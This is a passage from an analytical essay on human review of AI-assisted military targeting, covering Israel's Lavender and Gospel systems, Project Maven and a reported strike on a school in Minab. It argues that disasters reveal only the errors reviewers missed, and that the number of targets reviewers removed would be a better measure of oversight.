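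Reviewing the software's output could not catch harm that the rules permitted. An officer who correctly identified a junior militant, and correctly estimated that 15 civilians would die with him, could approve the strike under the rules that Abraham's sources described. Summers notes that in British targeting doctrine the legal adviser considers whether forces could strike lawfully and a policy adviser considers whether they should. More accurate software would not settle whether they should. Because the rules permitted some civilian deaths, the death toll in Gaza cannot be used to measure how often the software was wrong or how often reviewers caught its errors.

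Neither Lavender nor the Gospel is known to be a language model. Abraham's sources describe Lavender as scoring people from patterns in data. The cases are still relevant to human review of LLM output because the reviewer is in much the same position. He receives a conclusion drawn from more material than he can read, and someone else decides how long he has to check it. An LLM would also explain its conclusion in writing, but experiments suggest that explanations often make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at spotting a wrong one.

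Israel also uses language models, but less is publicly known about their role in targeting. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Revealed: Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* that an intelligence unit was training one on intercepted Arabic conversations.

### The errors nobody hears about

Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025), in *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role in who lives and who dies*, report an Israeli intelligence officer's account of an error he caught in time. He said a system had treated school students as potential militants based on a spreadsheet titled "finals", which was an exam list with at least 1,000 names. It isn't clear which system made the error, and the story rests on his word alone, but errors caught in time seldom become public because nothing visible happens afterwards.

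Disasters reveal only the errors that reviewers missed, so it is very hard to judge review from them. Suppose two headquarters each hit one wrong building. The news reports would look the same even if reviewers at the first had already removed 99 other wrong targets (a catch rate of 99 per cent) and reviewers at the second had removed only one (50 per cent).

Even the number of missed errors is uncertain. Investigators from several countries will examine a missile strike that hits a school full of children, but possibly no one will investigate one that hits a disused warehouse. If 1 per cent of the 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks of the war with Iran were misidentified, that would be 130 errors. The Minab strike alone isn't enough to tell whether the true number is nearer to 1 or 130.

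There is no good figure for error rates without AI to compare this with. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, carried out against Islamic State before Project Maven's software reached the field. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, whereas the American-led coalition's figures implied about one in 157. Many of the deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence. These numbers measure civilian deaths, not wrong targets, and the areas Khan and Gopal visited may not have been typical. Still, the two estimates for the same campaign differ by a factor of about thirty, so a claim that AI has raised or lowered the error rate needs much better evidence than anyone has published.

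Hindsight affects how people read these cases too. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that people who knew an event's outcome judged it to have been more likely beforehand than people who didn't know it. Painted walls and a football pitch look like obvious signs of a school to anyone who knows what happened in Minab. An analyst with hundreds of compounds to examine might have taken them for a base's sports ground, though the separate entrance would have been harder to explain.

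People who describe the strike may have a stake in how it is explained, including Palantir, which has contracts to protect. CNN's sources blamed commanders who ignored warnings, while Bloomberg's pointed to haste, staff cuts and overreliance on Maven. These explanations are compatible, but judging how much each factor mattered would require the unpublished inquiry.

If the reports about Minab are right, this one case is enough to show that several stages of human approval do not guarantee that anyone has checked what a building is used for. The number of proposed targets that reviewers removed before the first day of the war, and their reasons, may be a more useful measure than the number of stages. If they removed 200 because recent images showed civilians, the process worked far better than the strike on the school suggests, but if they removed only three, it hardly worked. The Pentagon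 could probably publish that number without revealing a source or a method.
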